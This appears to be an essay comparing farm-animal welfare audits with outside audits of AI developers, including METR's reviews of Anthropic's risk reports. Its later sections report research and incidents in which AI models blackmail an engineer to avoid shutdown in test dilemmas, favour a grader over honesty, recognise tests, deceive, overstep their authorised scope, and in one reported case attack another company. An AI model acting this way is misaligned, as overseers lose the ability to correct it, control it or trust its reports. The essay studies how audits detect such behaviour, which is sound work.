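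A panel of 50 experts decided how bad each problem had to be before somebody should intervene. By that standard, the share of farms needing intervention differed significantly between the groups only for dull coats, which were a problem on fewer Freedom Food farms. But a study of 53 farms can reliably detect only large differences. If half of the outside farms had needed intervention for lameness, the share among Freedom Food farms would have had to be 16 per cent or lower for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

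Main and Mullan (2012), in *Economic, education, encouragement and enforcement influences within farm assurance schemes*, list requirements that every British scheme included. Farmers had to write a herd health plan that covered lameness, look after sick animals promptly, keep records of medicines and provide enough bedding. None of these rules limited how many cows could be lame. Main and Mullan cite a survey of more than 200 farms on which an average of 36 per cent of cows were lame. An assessor could still have found a plan, treatment records and deep bedding on a farm with that much lameness.

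### Pigs in a German welfare programme

Germany's Initiative Tierwohl pays farmers extra for each pig for exceeding the legal minimum. At the time of the study, members had to provide 10 per cent more space and extra organic material, such as straw, for the pigs to explore, and have the barn climate and drinking water checked. Schale, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Implementation of an Animal Welfare Programme on a Farm*, compared 19 member farms with 16 others in Lower Saxony. The same person scored the pigs on every farm, so disagreement between assessors cannot explain the results.

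| Problem | Programme farms (2,968 pigs) | Other farms (2,651 pigs) |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third of the tail missing | 74.8% | 98.3% |
| Severely soiled with manure | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| Ear lesions | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Skin lesions | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Tail lesions | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Severe lameness | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stunted growth | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Lice or mange | 0% | 0% |
| Overall score (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.123 | 0.150 |
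| Overall score without tail length | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The overall score is the share of the eight problems that a pig has on average. The programme farms scored significantly better, but only because of tail length. Schale and colleagues recalculated the score without tail length, because farms that fatten pigs usually buy piglets whose tails have already been docked, and found no significant difference.

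Leaving tail length out is fair to the farmers, but it may understate the programme's benefit. Farmers dock tails to prevent biting, so a farm that keeps more tails long would normally have more bites. The programme farms had more long tails but slightly fewer tail lesions, although the difference in lesions was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

If tail length is left out, manure accounts for 72 per cent of the score on the programme farms and 64 per cent on the others. If manure is left out too, the scores are 0.011 and 0.013 respectively. Schale and colleagues suggest that the extra space may have made the pigs dirtier, because less manure gets through a slatted floor when fewer pigs stand on it. If so, the extra space worsened the programme farms' scores even though it was probably good for the pigs.

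Conditions in the two groups were fairly similar, which made any effect harder to find. Some farms outside the programme gave their pigs more room than the law required, and 11 of the 16 provided organic material. Four of the 19 programme farms appear to have provided only inorganic material, although the programme required organic. The programme farms did better on one process measure, with fewer drinkers at the wrong flow rate.

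Schale and colleagues also point out that every farm had volunteered for the study and that serious problems were rare in both groups. These farms were already well run, so the programme had little to improve. The study gives buyers no reason to expect healthier pigs from member farms like these, but it doesn't show what the programme would achieve on badly run farms.

### Assured farms and welfare law

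KilBride and colleagues at the University of Warwick made a much larger comparison for Defra, the British farming ministry. For their report, *Does membership of a Farm Assurance Scheme affect compliance with Animal Welfare*, they matched the records of nearly 39,000 government inspections between 2003 and 2008 with the membership lists of 15 assurance and organic schemes.

Inspectors had given each visit one of four codes. Code A meant that the farmer complied with both the law and the official welfare guidance, and code B meant that the farmer complied only with the law. Code C meant that the farmer had broken the law without harming the animals, and code D meant that there was evidence of unnecessary pain or distress. The researchers counted C and D together as breaches and adjusted for factors such as the reason for the visit and the number of animals inspected.

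| Animals | Odds of a breach if assured, relative to no known certificate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Sheep | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| Poultry | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.82 |
| Pigs | 0.68 | 0.45 to 1.04 |

If inspectors found breaches on 20 per cent of visits to uncertified cattle farms, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean they found breaches on about 12 per cent of visits to certified ones. The interval for pigs includes 1, so the apparent benefit there could be due to chance. The true differences may be larger than those in the table, because the comparison group included members of schemes that did not take part in the study.

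Most inspections followed a complaint or some other reason for suspicion. The government also chose some farms at random, to check that farmers receiving subsidies were obeying the rules. On the random visits, inspectors found breaches at 14 of 644 assured farms (2.2 per cent) and 86 of 608 uncertified ones (14.1 per cent). This is the most favourable result for certification in any of these studies.

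However, this result is almost entirely about compliance. Across all the random visits, inspectors gave code C 104 times and code D 4 times, so very few of the breaches had harmed the animals. The Warwick researchers asked people quoting their results to say that compliance with the law was greater, not that welfare was better. They pointed out that inspectors could give code A to both a farm with caged hens and a farm with uncaged hens.

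Certified farms also had some serious failures. Inspectors responding to complaints found a breach on 31.8 per cent of visits to certified farms and 40.9 per cent of visits to uncertified farms. Complaints about certified farms were less likely to be justified, but they were still justified too often for inspectors to ignore them.

### Farmers who choose to join

None of these studies can show that certification caused the differences, because farmers chose whether to join. The Warwick researchers gave two explanations for their result. Extra inspections might make farmers more careful, or farmers who already obeyed the law might be more likely to sign up.

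Self-selection alone can produce a sizeable gap in lameness between members and non-members of a scheme, even if the scheme has no effect. Suppose half of all dairy farmers are careful and 15 per cent of their cows are lame, compared with 30 per cent for the other half. If 80 per cent of the careful farmers join the scheme and 40 per cent of the others do, members will average 20 per cent lame cows and non-members about 26 per cent.

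Selection can also hide a scheme's benefit. Buyers often insist on a certificate, so nearly every farmer may join, and the few who do not may be unusual in other ways. For instance, they may sell from their own farm shops and keep small herds that they know well. Comparing members with these non-members would show little about what the scheme had done for ordinary farms.

The Warwick researchers proposed following farms as they join and leave schemes. Comparing each farm with itself would remove the effect of any difference between farmers that stays the same over time. A farmer might still join just after making other improvements, so the best design would admit farms to an oversubscribed scheme in random order and compare those admitted with those still waiting.

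### Abuse at inspected slaughterhouses and farms

Undercover films show what happened at a few sites when staff did not know anyone was filming.

In January 2008, the Humane Society of the United States released footage from Hallmark/Westland, a slaughterhouse in Chino, California, that supplied beef for school lunches. A Humane Society investigator who had taken a job there filmed workers using forklifts, electric prods and a water hose on cows too weak to stand. Federal inspectors worked at the plant throughout this period. In February, the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, the largest beef recall in American history.

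The legal reason for the recall was that the plant had not always called a government vet when a cow collapsed after passing its pre-slaughter inspection. The vet was required to examine the cow again before it could be slaughtered. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general concluded later that year that plant staff had deliberately bypassed required inspections and that government inspectors had failed to follow their own procedures.

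RSPCA Assured faced similar accusations in June 2024, when the campaign group Animal Rising published footage from 45 of its member farms, some of it showing injured and dead animals. The RSPCA ordered a review, which included unannounced visits to more than 200 members, and reported that the scheme was operating effectively. It also promised to improve how the scheme monitored farms. In December 2024, after Animal Rising also released footage from slaughterhouses, the RSPCA's president, Chris Packham, and one of its vice-presidents, Caroline Lucas, resigned.

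Neither side's evidence settles how common serious problems are on RSPCA Assured farms. Campaigners choose where to film and which clips to publish, so their footage can show that abuse or neglect occurred but not how often. The review covered more farms, but the charity that commissioned it also owns the scheme.

### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

The closest AI equivalent to these comparisons is a case in which outsiders checked a developer's published assessment against its internal data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the risks of AI speeding up AI research, which could leave people less time to deal with the dangers of each new model. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold meant to give early warning of this acceleration.

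In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

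METR read both versions and published its conclusions in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

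The public report therefore understated the acceleration mainly by leaving out Anthropic's doubts. A measurement of 1.97 is hardly different from 2, but when a safety threshold is that close, readers need to know that Anthropic considers it plausible that the true figure is on the other side of it.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR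 did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

| What METR looked at | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth in Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8; between 1.1 and 2.9 with other methods of analysis |
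| The same growth when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times | METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure |
| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | About 80 per cent | Substantial; a subjective estimate |
| How much faster staff felt they were working | About 12 times | Very loose; informal polls on Slack, a chat service |

The last row shows that an easy measure can be misleading. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful. METR relied much more on measured progress in the models and arrived at a figure about a sixth as large.

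The two estimates of "about 2" measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the company's progress with its earlier rate. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 1). But Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in that earlier period, so the speed-up over having no AI at all would be higher. METR's estimate also describes October, while the August report covered models from July. METR's result therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's public statement was false when it was made.

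Internal access to unreleased models changed the conclusion about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that including the unreleased models makes that reading untenable and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

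METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included an analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, especially in a report about the dangers of faster research, but the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

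Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed of its current models.

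*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review of another part of the August report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. A reader who looked only at redactions would have trusted this review more than the November assessment, even though the November team saw far more of the underlying evidence.

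Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, had a different weakness. METR (2026) agreed with its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR also cited earlier research showing that people struggle to accurately answer surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

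### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

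Like SaferAI's ratings, these scores are based on what companies published, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The low average shows that outsiders could not confirm that companies had kept the promise, but it does not show that companies broke it.

Companies can also change their commitments. According to its August report, Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its February report. A new threshold may be an improvement, particularly when reviewers have criticised the old argument. But after such a change, a developer can comply with its current framework while doing something an earlier version ruled out, so a finding of compliance means little unless the auditor states which version they used.

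### Four causes of a gap

When a site passes an audit and its outcomes are poor, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Cause | What happened | How an investigator could recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong standard | The site met the standard, but the standard did not secure the outcome | A second, more thorough audit against the same standard also ends in a pass | Schemes required plans for lameness but set no limit on lame cows |
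| Poor checking | The site fell short and the auditor missed it | Another auditor finds the failure in the same evidence | The city and the state comptroller disagreed about the same 32 companies under Local Law 144 |
| Stale finding | The site passed and then changed | Dated records place the change after the audit | A cow passed inspection at Hallmark/Westland and then collapsed |
| Concealment | The site hid or staged the evidence | Hidden cameras, unannounced visits or staff contradict what the auditor saw | Hallmark/Westland's staff bypassed inspections |

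Hallmark/Westland appears twice in the table and also belongs under poor checking, because government inspectors did not follow their own procedures. Each failure made the others worse. A cow's collapse after inspection would have mattered less if staff had reported it, and more careful inspectors would have made it harder to hide.

Schale and colleagues visited each farm only once, so nobody can tell why some German programme farms had no organic material. The auditor may have been careless, or the farms may have stopped buying straw after the audit or put some out only for the auditor's visit. The auditor's dated notes and the farms' receipts would probably settle the question.

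Anthropic's safeguards provide an example from AI. The company's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic noticed the gap late and then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This looks like poor checking by the company. Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025. The gap does not prove that it should have lost the certificate, since the standard lets a company choose what to monitor. But a customer who took the certificate to mean that the safeguards were working would have been mistaken, because they would have been relying on the wrong standard.

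The August statement about research speed is harder to classify. Anthropic disclosed its doubts to METR in the private version but left them out of the version everyone else read. The threshold, a factor of 2, is also part of the problem. METR had eleven weeks and unusually good access, and still could not rule out a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. With a method that imprecise, no auditor could say confidently whether a company was just above or just below the threshold.

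Concealment is the hardest cause to rule out. At Hallmark/Westland, an investigator had to work undercover to find what the inspectors had missed. METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic provided, and had cautioned after an earlier review that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game them. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to do so, but if a less cooperative developer left its worst results out of the records, reviewers working this way would probably not discover the omission.

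## What happens when audits measure outcomes

Most of the schemes in those comparisons certified farms mainly on provision and management. Since 1999, several audit programmes in the United States and Britain have also counted problems in the animals themselves, and most of those problems have become less common. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the audits caused, and whether some scores improved without any improvement in the animals' condition.

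### Feather loss in British hens

The Soil Association and Freedom Food schemes began scoring feather loss in 2011, checking 50 hens at each annual visit. Mullan and colleagues compared results from 830 farms in the first year with those from 743 in the second, and also asked farmers what changes they had made.

| Hens with feather loss | 2011/12 | 2012/13 |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, any loss | 31.8% | 20.8% |
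| Head and neck, moderate or severe | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Back and vent, any loss | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Back and vent, moderate or severe | 12.6% | 8.3% |

If the same change occurred in all of Britain's estimated 18 million uncaged hens, about 1.8 million more birds had full plumage in the second year.

Changes in flock age, beak trimming or the farms sampled do not explain the fall in feather loss. Hens lose feathers as they age, but the average flock was 45 weeks old in both years. The share of flocks with trimmed beaks also stayed the same, at 79 per cent. Feather loss fell on the 329 farms that assessors visited in both years, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and breed. The schemes added the vent to the scored area partway through the first year, which if anything should have made the second year look worse.

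But the study had no control group, and others besides the schemes were trying to reduce feather loss. Researchers were publishing advice, egg companies were training their field staff, and the government intended to ban beak trimming from 2016, which gave farmers a strong reason to learn how to prevent pecking. The changes farmers reported don't show what caused the improvement either, since most of those changes did not predict which flocks improved. The Lambton trial, which did have control flocks, is better evidence that management can reduce the damage, but it did not test whether scoring hens leads farmers to change their management.

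The assessors may also have become more lenient. Freedom Food had trained only 12 assessors, and its farms made up about nine-tenths of the sample, so a shared shift in how strictly the assessors scored could have changed the national figure. No independent team rescored a sample of flocks to check.

One other outcome, mortality, worsened. Farmers' records of deaths in their previous flock averaged 7.2 per cent in the first year and 9.1 per cent in the second. This rise is a reason to track more than one outcome, although it does not show that better-feathered hens died more often, because the deaths occurred before the scored flock arrived.

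### Lameness on Red Tractor dairy farms

Red Tractor added outcome measures to its dairy audits in October 2013, when the scheme covered 11,500 farms and about 95 per cent of British milk. Assessors looked at about ten cows per farm, too few to judge a herd but enough for a national estimate. *National farm assurance scheme demonstrates welfare outcome improvements for sustainable intensification* (Mullan, Wiltshire and colleagues) reports the results of nearly 20,000 audits.

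| Estimated share of cows | 2013/14 | 2015/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lame | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Dirty | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Hair loss, lesions or swellings | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| Too fat | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Too thin | 3.3% | 3.8% |

Four of the five problems became less common, while average milk yields stayed at or above their 2013 level. The improvement seems to have begun before some farms had their first scored visit. Red Tractor inspected dairy farms every 18 months and had spent about two years telling farmers that the change was coming, so the researchers attribute some of the improvement to the preparations. Lameness may also have been falling already for other reasons, which the scheme could not rule out because it had no earlier scores.

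The larger doubt is whether the assessors' figures are accurate. Assessors recorded no more than 10 per cent of cows as lame, while a research team working in the same period found an average of 32 per cent. Differences in method explain some of the gap. Lameness peaks in winter, when researchers often visit, and assessors in practice scored few cows that were lying down. On 14 farms, Mullan and colleagues found that 29 per cent of lying cows were lame, but the rate among standing cows was 22 per cent, still well above the assessors' figure. They concluded that other factors also contributed, probably including under-reporting by assessors.

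They argue that comparisons between years are still valid because assessors used the same method throughout, but this is true only if assessors missed the same share of lame cows each year. Suppose 32 per cent of cows were lame in every year. If assessors recorded 31 per cent of the lame cows in the first year and 25 per cent in the third, they would report a fall in lameness from about 10 per cent to 8 per cent, although the actual rate had not changed.

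There is some evidence against such a drift. Assessors had to pass regular online tests in which they scored videos of walking cows, and the average number of attempts they needed fell from 4.9 to 3.5. But the tests only measure whether assessors can recognise a lame cow, not whether they will record one while the farmer is watching.

### Slaughterhouse audits with a pass mark

The two British programmes set no limit on how many animals could be affected. American restaurant chains adopted limits from a voluntary industry standard and could stop buying from a slaughterhouse that did not meet them. McDonald's began auditing its beef suppliers in 1999, and Wendy's and Burger King followed within two years. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, worked with all three companies and trained their auditors.

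The auditor watches about 100 cattle and answers yes or no for each one. A plant has to pass every measure, so clean floors or good records cannot make up for bad stunning. Grandin (2012), in *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, gives these limits for cattle:

| What the auditor counts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Cattle stunned with a single shot | At least 95% |
| Cattle unconscious before workers hoist them | 100% |
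| Cattle that moo or bellow around the stunning area | At most 3%, or 5% if a device holds the head |
| Animals that fall | At most 1% |
| Acts of abuse, such as dragging an animal that cannot walk | None |

Auditors also count how many animals workers move with an electric goad.

In a 1996 survey for the US Department of Agriculture, only 3 of 10 plants stunned at least 95 per cent of their cattle with a single shot. By 1999, 90 per cent of audited plants met that threshold, as Grandin (2005) reports in *Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants*, and scores stayed high through 2002. In 2010, all 30 beef plants in the data from two restaurant companies met it. The average share of cattle that bellowed fell from 7.7 per cent in 1996 to 1.7 per cent in 2002, and the worst plant's figure fell from 32 to 6 per cent.

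Many of the remedies were cheap. Poor maintenance had been the main cause of bad stunning, so plants began servicing their stun guns properly. One plant made four changes to its stunning box, including a non-slip floor and a lamp at the entrance. The share of cattle stunned with one shot rose from 93 to 97 per cent, which turned a fail into a pass, and the share moved with electric prods fell from 31 to 7 per cent. The audit did not require a lamp, and managers could look for whatever worked in their own building and count the bellowing themselves to check the results.

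Suppliers had a strong reason to pass McDonald's audits. A supplier that failed could be suspended for 30 or 60 days, or permanently removed from the approved list, according to AVMA's *Assessing the state of the cattle slaughter industry*. After McDonald's dropped a major plant in 1999, many managers started their own audits.

A pass mark works better here than it would for feather loss because the sample is larger and failures are rarer. If results for different cattle are independent, a plant that stuns 97 per cent of its cattle correctly will pass a 100-animal check about 92 per cent of the time, and one that stuns 90 per cent correctly will pass about 6 per cent of the time. The check cannot reliably distinguish a plant at 94 per cent from one at 96 per cent, but a plant with a broken stun gun will nearly always fail.

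The evidence that the audits caused the improvement is good but incomplete. The 1996 survey was small, and plants that lost their contracts dropped out of the later figures, which would raise the average even if no plant improved. Grandin, who helped to build the programme she is assessing, credits the restaurants but also government vets, who enforced the slaughter laws more strictly during the 2000s.

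The best comparison comes from only four beef plants, which joined the audits in 2002, and three of them failed. One stunned only 19 per cent of its cattle with the first shot, because it had a broken stunner and an untrained operator. Evidently, not all plants outside the programme had improved on their own.

Slaughterhouse inspections can also provide evidence about welfare on the farm. *Comparative Analysis of Animal Welfare in Three Broiler Slaughterhouses and Associated Farms* (Saraiva, Santos and colleagues, 2024) assessed flocks of meat chickens using signs such as footpad dermatitis, an inflammation of the skin under the foot. This measure is hard to fake because a farmer cannot heal a flock's feet on the way to slaughter. But the study compares flocks with one another, so it does not establish whether birds' feet improve once farmers know that someone will score the birds.

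### What inspectors write down

Outcome measures may also change what inspectors notice. For *Use of welfare outcome information in three types of dairy farm inspection*, Lin, Mullan and Main (2018) read the comments in 512 inspection reports, mostly from 2010 and 2011. Red Tractor's dairy scheme did not yet score cows. The Soil Association's assessors had to look at 20 cows and count those that were lame, thin or coughing, or had skin lesions or swollen hocks. Government inspectors checked whether farmers receiving subsidies obeyed welfare law.

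| Inspection | Reports | Comments about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Red Tractor dairy scheme | 449 | 2.8% |
| Soil Association | 37 | About 25% |
| Government | 26 | 30% |

More than half of the Soil Association's outcome comments were the five compulsory counts. Excluding those, about 13 per cent of its comments still concerned outcomes, more than four times Red Tractor's share. Having to examine the cows for the counts may have led assessors to pay more attention to outcomes during the rest of the inspection. But the study compared different schemes in the same period, and the Soil Association had also given its assessors special training, so the effect of the requirement alone is unknown.

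Recording an outcome did not necessarily affect the decision. Lin and colleagues had reports on 37 farms from both private schemes, the Soil Association and Red Tractor. Soil Association assessors found some breach of the rules on 7 of the 17 farms where they had recorded an affected cow, and on 7 of the 20 where they had not. Red Tractor assessors found breaches on 9 of the same 17 farms and 11 of the same 20. Many of these rules did not concern lameness or lesions. The counts of affected cows also had no pass mark, so an assessor could record a problem in one part of the form and approve the farm in another.

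When government inspectors found a breach, 11 of their 16 comments described the animals, compared with 17 of 734 in the Red Tractor reports. Their findings could cost a farmer part of a subsidy, so the inspectors had reason to document the harm in detail.

The Soil Association's counts also look too low. Its assessors recorded 1.8 per cent of cows as lame, while other researchers had estimated about 24 per cent on British organic farms. Lin and colleagues suggest that assessors may not notice mild problems, or may leave them out to avoid an argument with the farmer. If assessors are avoiding arguments, a stricter penalty could make the figures less accurate by giving them more reason not to report a lame cow.

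### Scores that improve by harming the animal

Gaming means improving a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Beak trimming shows how this could happen with an injury score. Workers remove the tip of a chick's beak so that she does less damage if she pecks other hens as an adult. In the feather-loss study, trimmed flocks had about three times the odds of untrimmed flocks of showing no feather loss on the back and vent, though trimming made no difference to feather loss on the head and neck.

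Beak trimming protects other hens from a painful injury, and farmers did it long before anyone scored feather loss. But a trimmed hen has lost part of her beak and may still live in the conditions that make hens peck. An audit that counted only missing feathers would give a farm the same credit for trimming beaks as for providing straw bales and natural cover. The share of trimmed flocks did not change between the two years, so there is no sign that the British schemes encouraged trimming, but a scheme that expelled farms for feather loss might.

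Tail docking has the same effect on a count of bitten tails. Farms in Germany's Initiative Tierwohl kept more of their pigs' tails long, and a count of lesions alone would have missed most of what this achieved.

An audit that scores outcomes therefore also needs a process rule. The rule might forbid trimming or require the scheme to compare trimmed flocks only with each other. *Practical Application of the Five Domains Animal Welfare Framework* applies the first kind of rule to housing. If a buyer's guideline prohibits small battery cages, a farm that uses them fails the audit regardless of its other scores.

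The slaughterhouse audits needed such a rule because counting the use of electric goads could lead workers to use worse methods. Grandin has often seen people move a stubborn animal by hitting it hard or poking it in sensitive places instead. She considers a short shock preferable, so she opposes a complete ban on goads. Abuse is an automatic failure, so a plant cannot pass the audit by beating its cattle to reduce goad use.

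### Animals and days that the auditor misses

A farmer could also improve a score by moving the worst animals out of sight. If 20 cows in a herd of 100 are lame and the farmer puts ten of them in a distant field, an assessor who sees the remaining 90 will record 11 per cent as lame instead of 20. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. An assessor could make this harder by comparing the number of cows presented with the herd register and asking to see the rest.

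Bias can arise even when the farmer is honest. Red Tractor's assessors were supposed to make cows that were lying down stand up for scoring, but they usually chose the nearest cow that was already standing. Lame cows spend more time lying down, so this shortcut would lower the recorded rate of lameness.

There is also little direct evidence on whether farms score better when they know an auditor is coming. Advance notice probably matters most for measures of how people treat animals, because workers can stop using goads for a morning. It should matter less for measures such as lameness and feather loss, which farms can't reverse overnight.

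By 2012, cameras in 23 slaughterhouses let outside auditors watch over the internet and score animal handling at random times of day, so workers could not predict when they would be scored. Grandin recommends the method but does not compare the video scores with scores from in-person visits. Comparing the two at the same plants would give a direct estimate of how much people improve their conduct when an auditor visits.

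### Training a model on cases like the test

An AI developer can improve a test score by training the model on similar cases. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how far the improvement extends beyond those cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this at Anthropic with three tests built around fictional dilemmas. In each, the model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

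The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, different kinds of extra training, then measured how often each copy misbehaved. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
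| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models did equally well on these tests, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covered a much wider range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. In its training conversations, the user had the dilemma and the AI had no temptation to resist, so the model could not have succeeded just by recognising a familiar scenario.

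In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about AIs that act well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Training a model on cases that resemble the test can, like beak trimming, remove the visible damage and leave the cause in place. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Anthropic used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained without it. The later models also differed from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

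The separate audit is also a test, and the study did not measure how any of these models behaved with customers. It does show that an auditor should ask about process, specifically what a model was trained on, before giving it credit for a score, because the answer can change what the score means.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

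In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

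The effect of the grader is the difference between the two copies:

gap = promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

They did this with copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training. The training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
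|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader valued honesty. An auditor who tested both models only under that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. If the auditor tested them only under the other condition, the conclusion would be that the model had become much less honest. Both results would be accurate, but the auditor could not learn from either one alone that the model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

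The researchers found a similar trend when the conflict was over harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, without a grader. The researchers had also checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified each model's target on a set of short programming tasks.

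The versions of o3 in the experiment had no safety training, so these results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks, and the beliefs came from artificial documents. The experiment still shows a risk for any audit that relies on test scores, because more training could raise the scores while making them less informative. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is another reason for auditors to be cautious about good results.

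The reason for a good score matters much more in AI than in livestock auditing. A farmer who treats lame cows only because an assessor will score them still ends up with sounder cows, and the cows stay sound after the assessor leaves. If Red Tractor's farmers acted before their first scored visit purely to look good, the animals still benefited. But a model that behaves well only to satisfy a grader may stop when it believes that no grader is involved.

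### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Outcome tests have changed at least one major release decision. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of how it reported its actions.

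An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had run its safety tests would have recorded the same finding whether the model passed or failed. The decision depended on the results and on a standard that the company was prepared to enforce even to its own disadvantage. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds, according to its *path to astra*.

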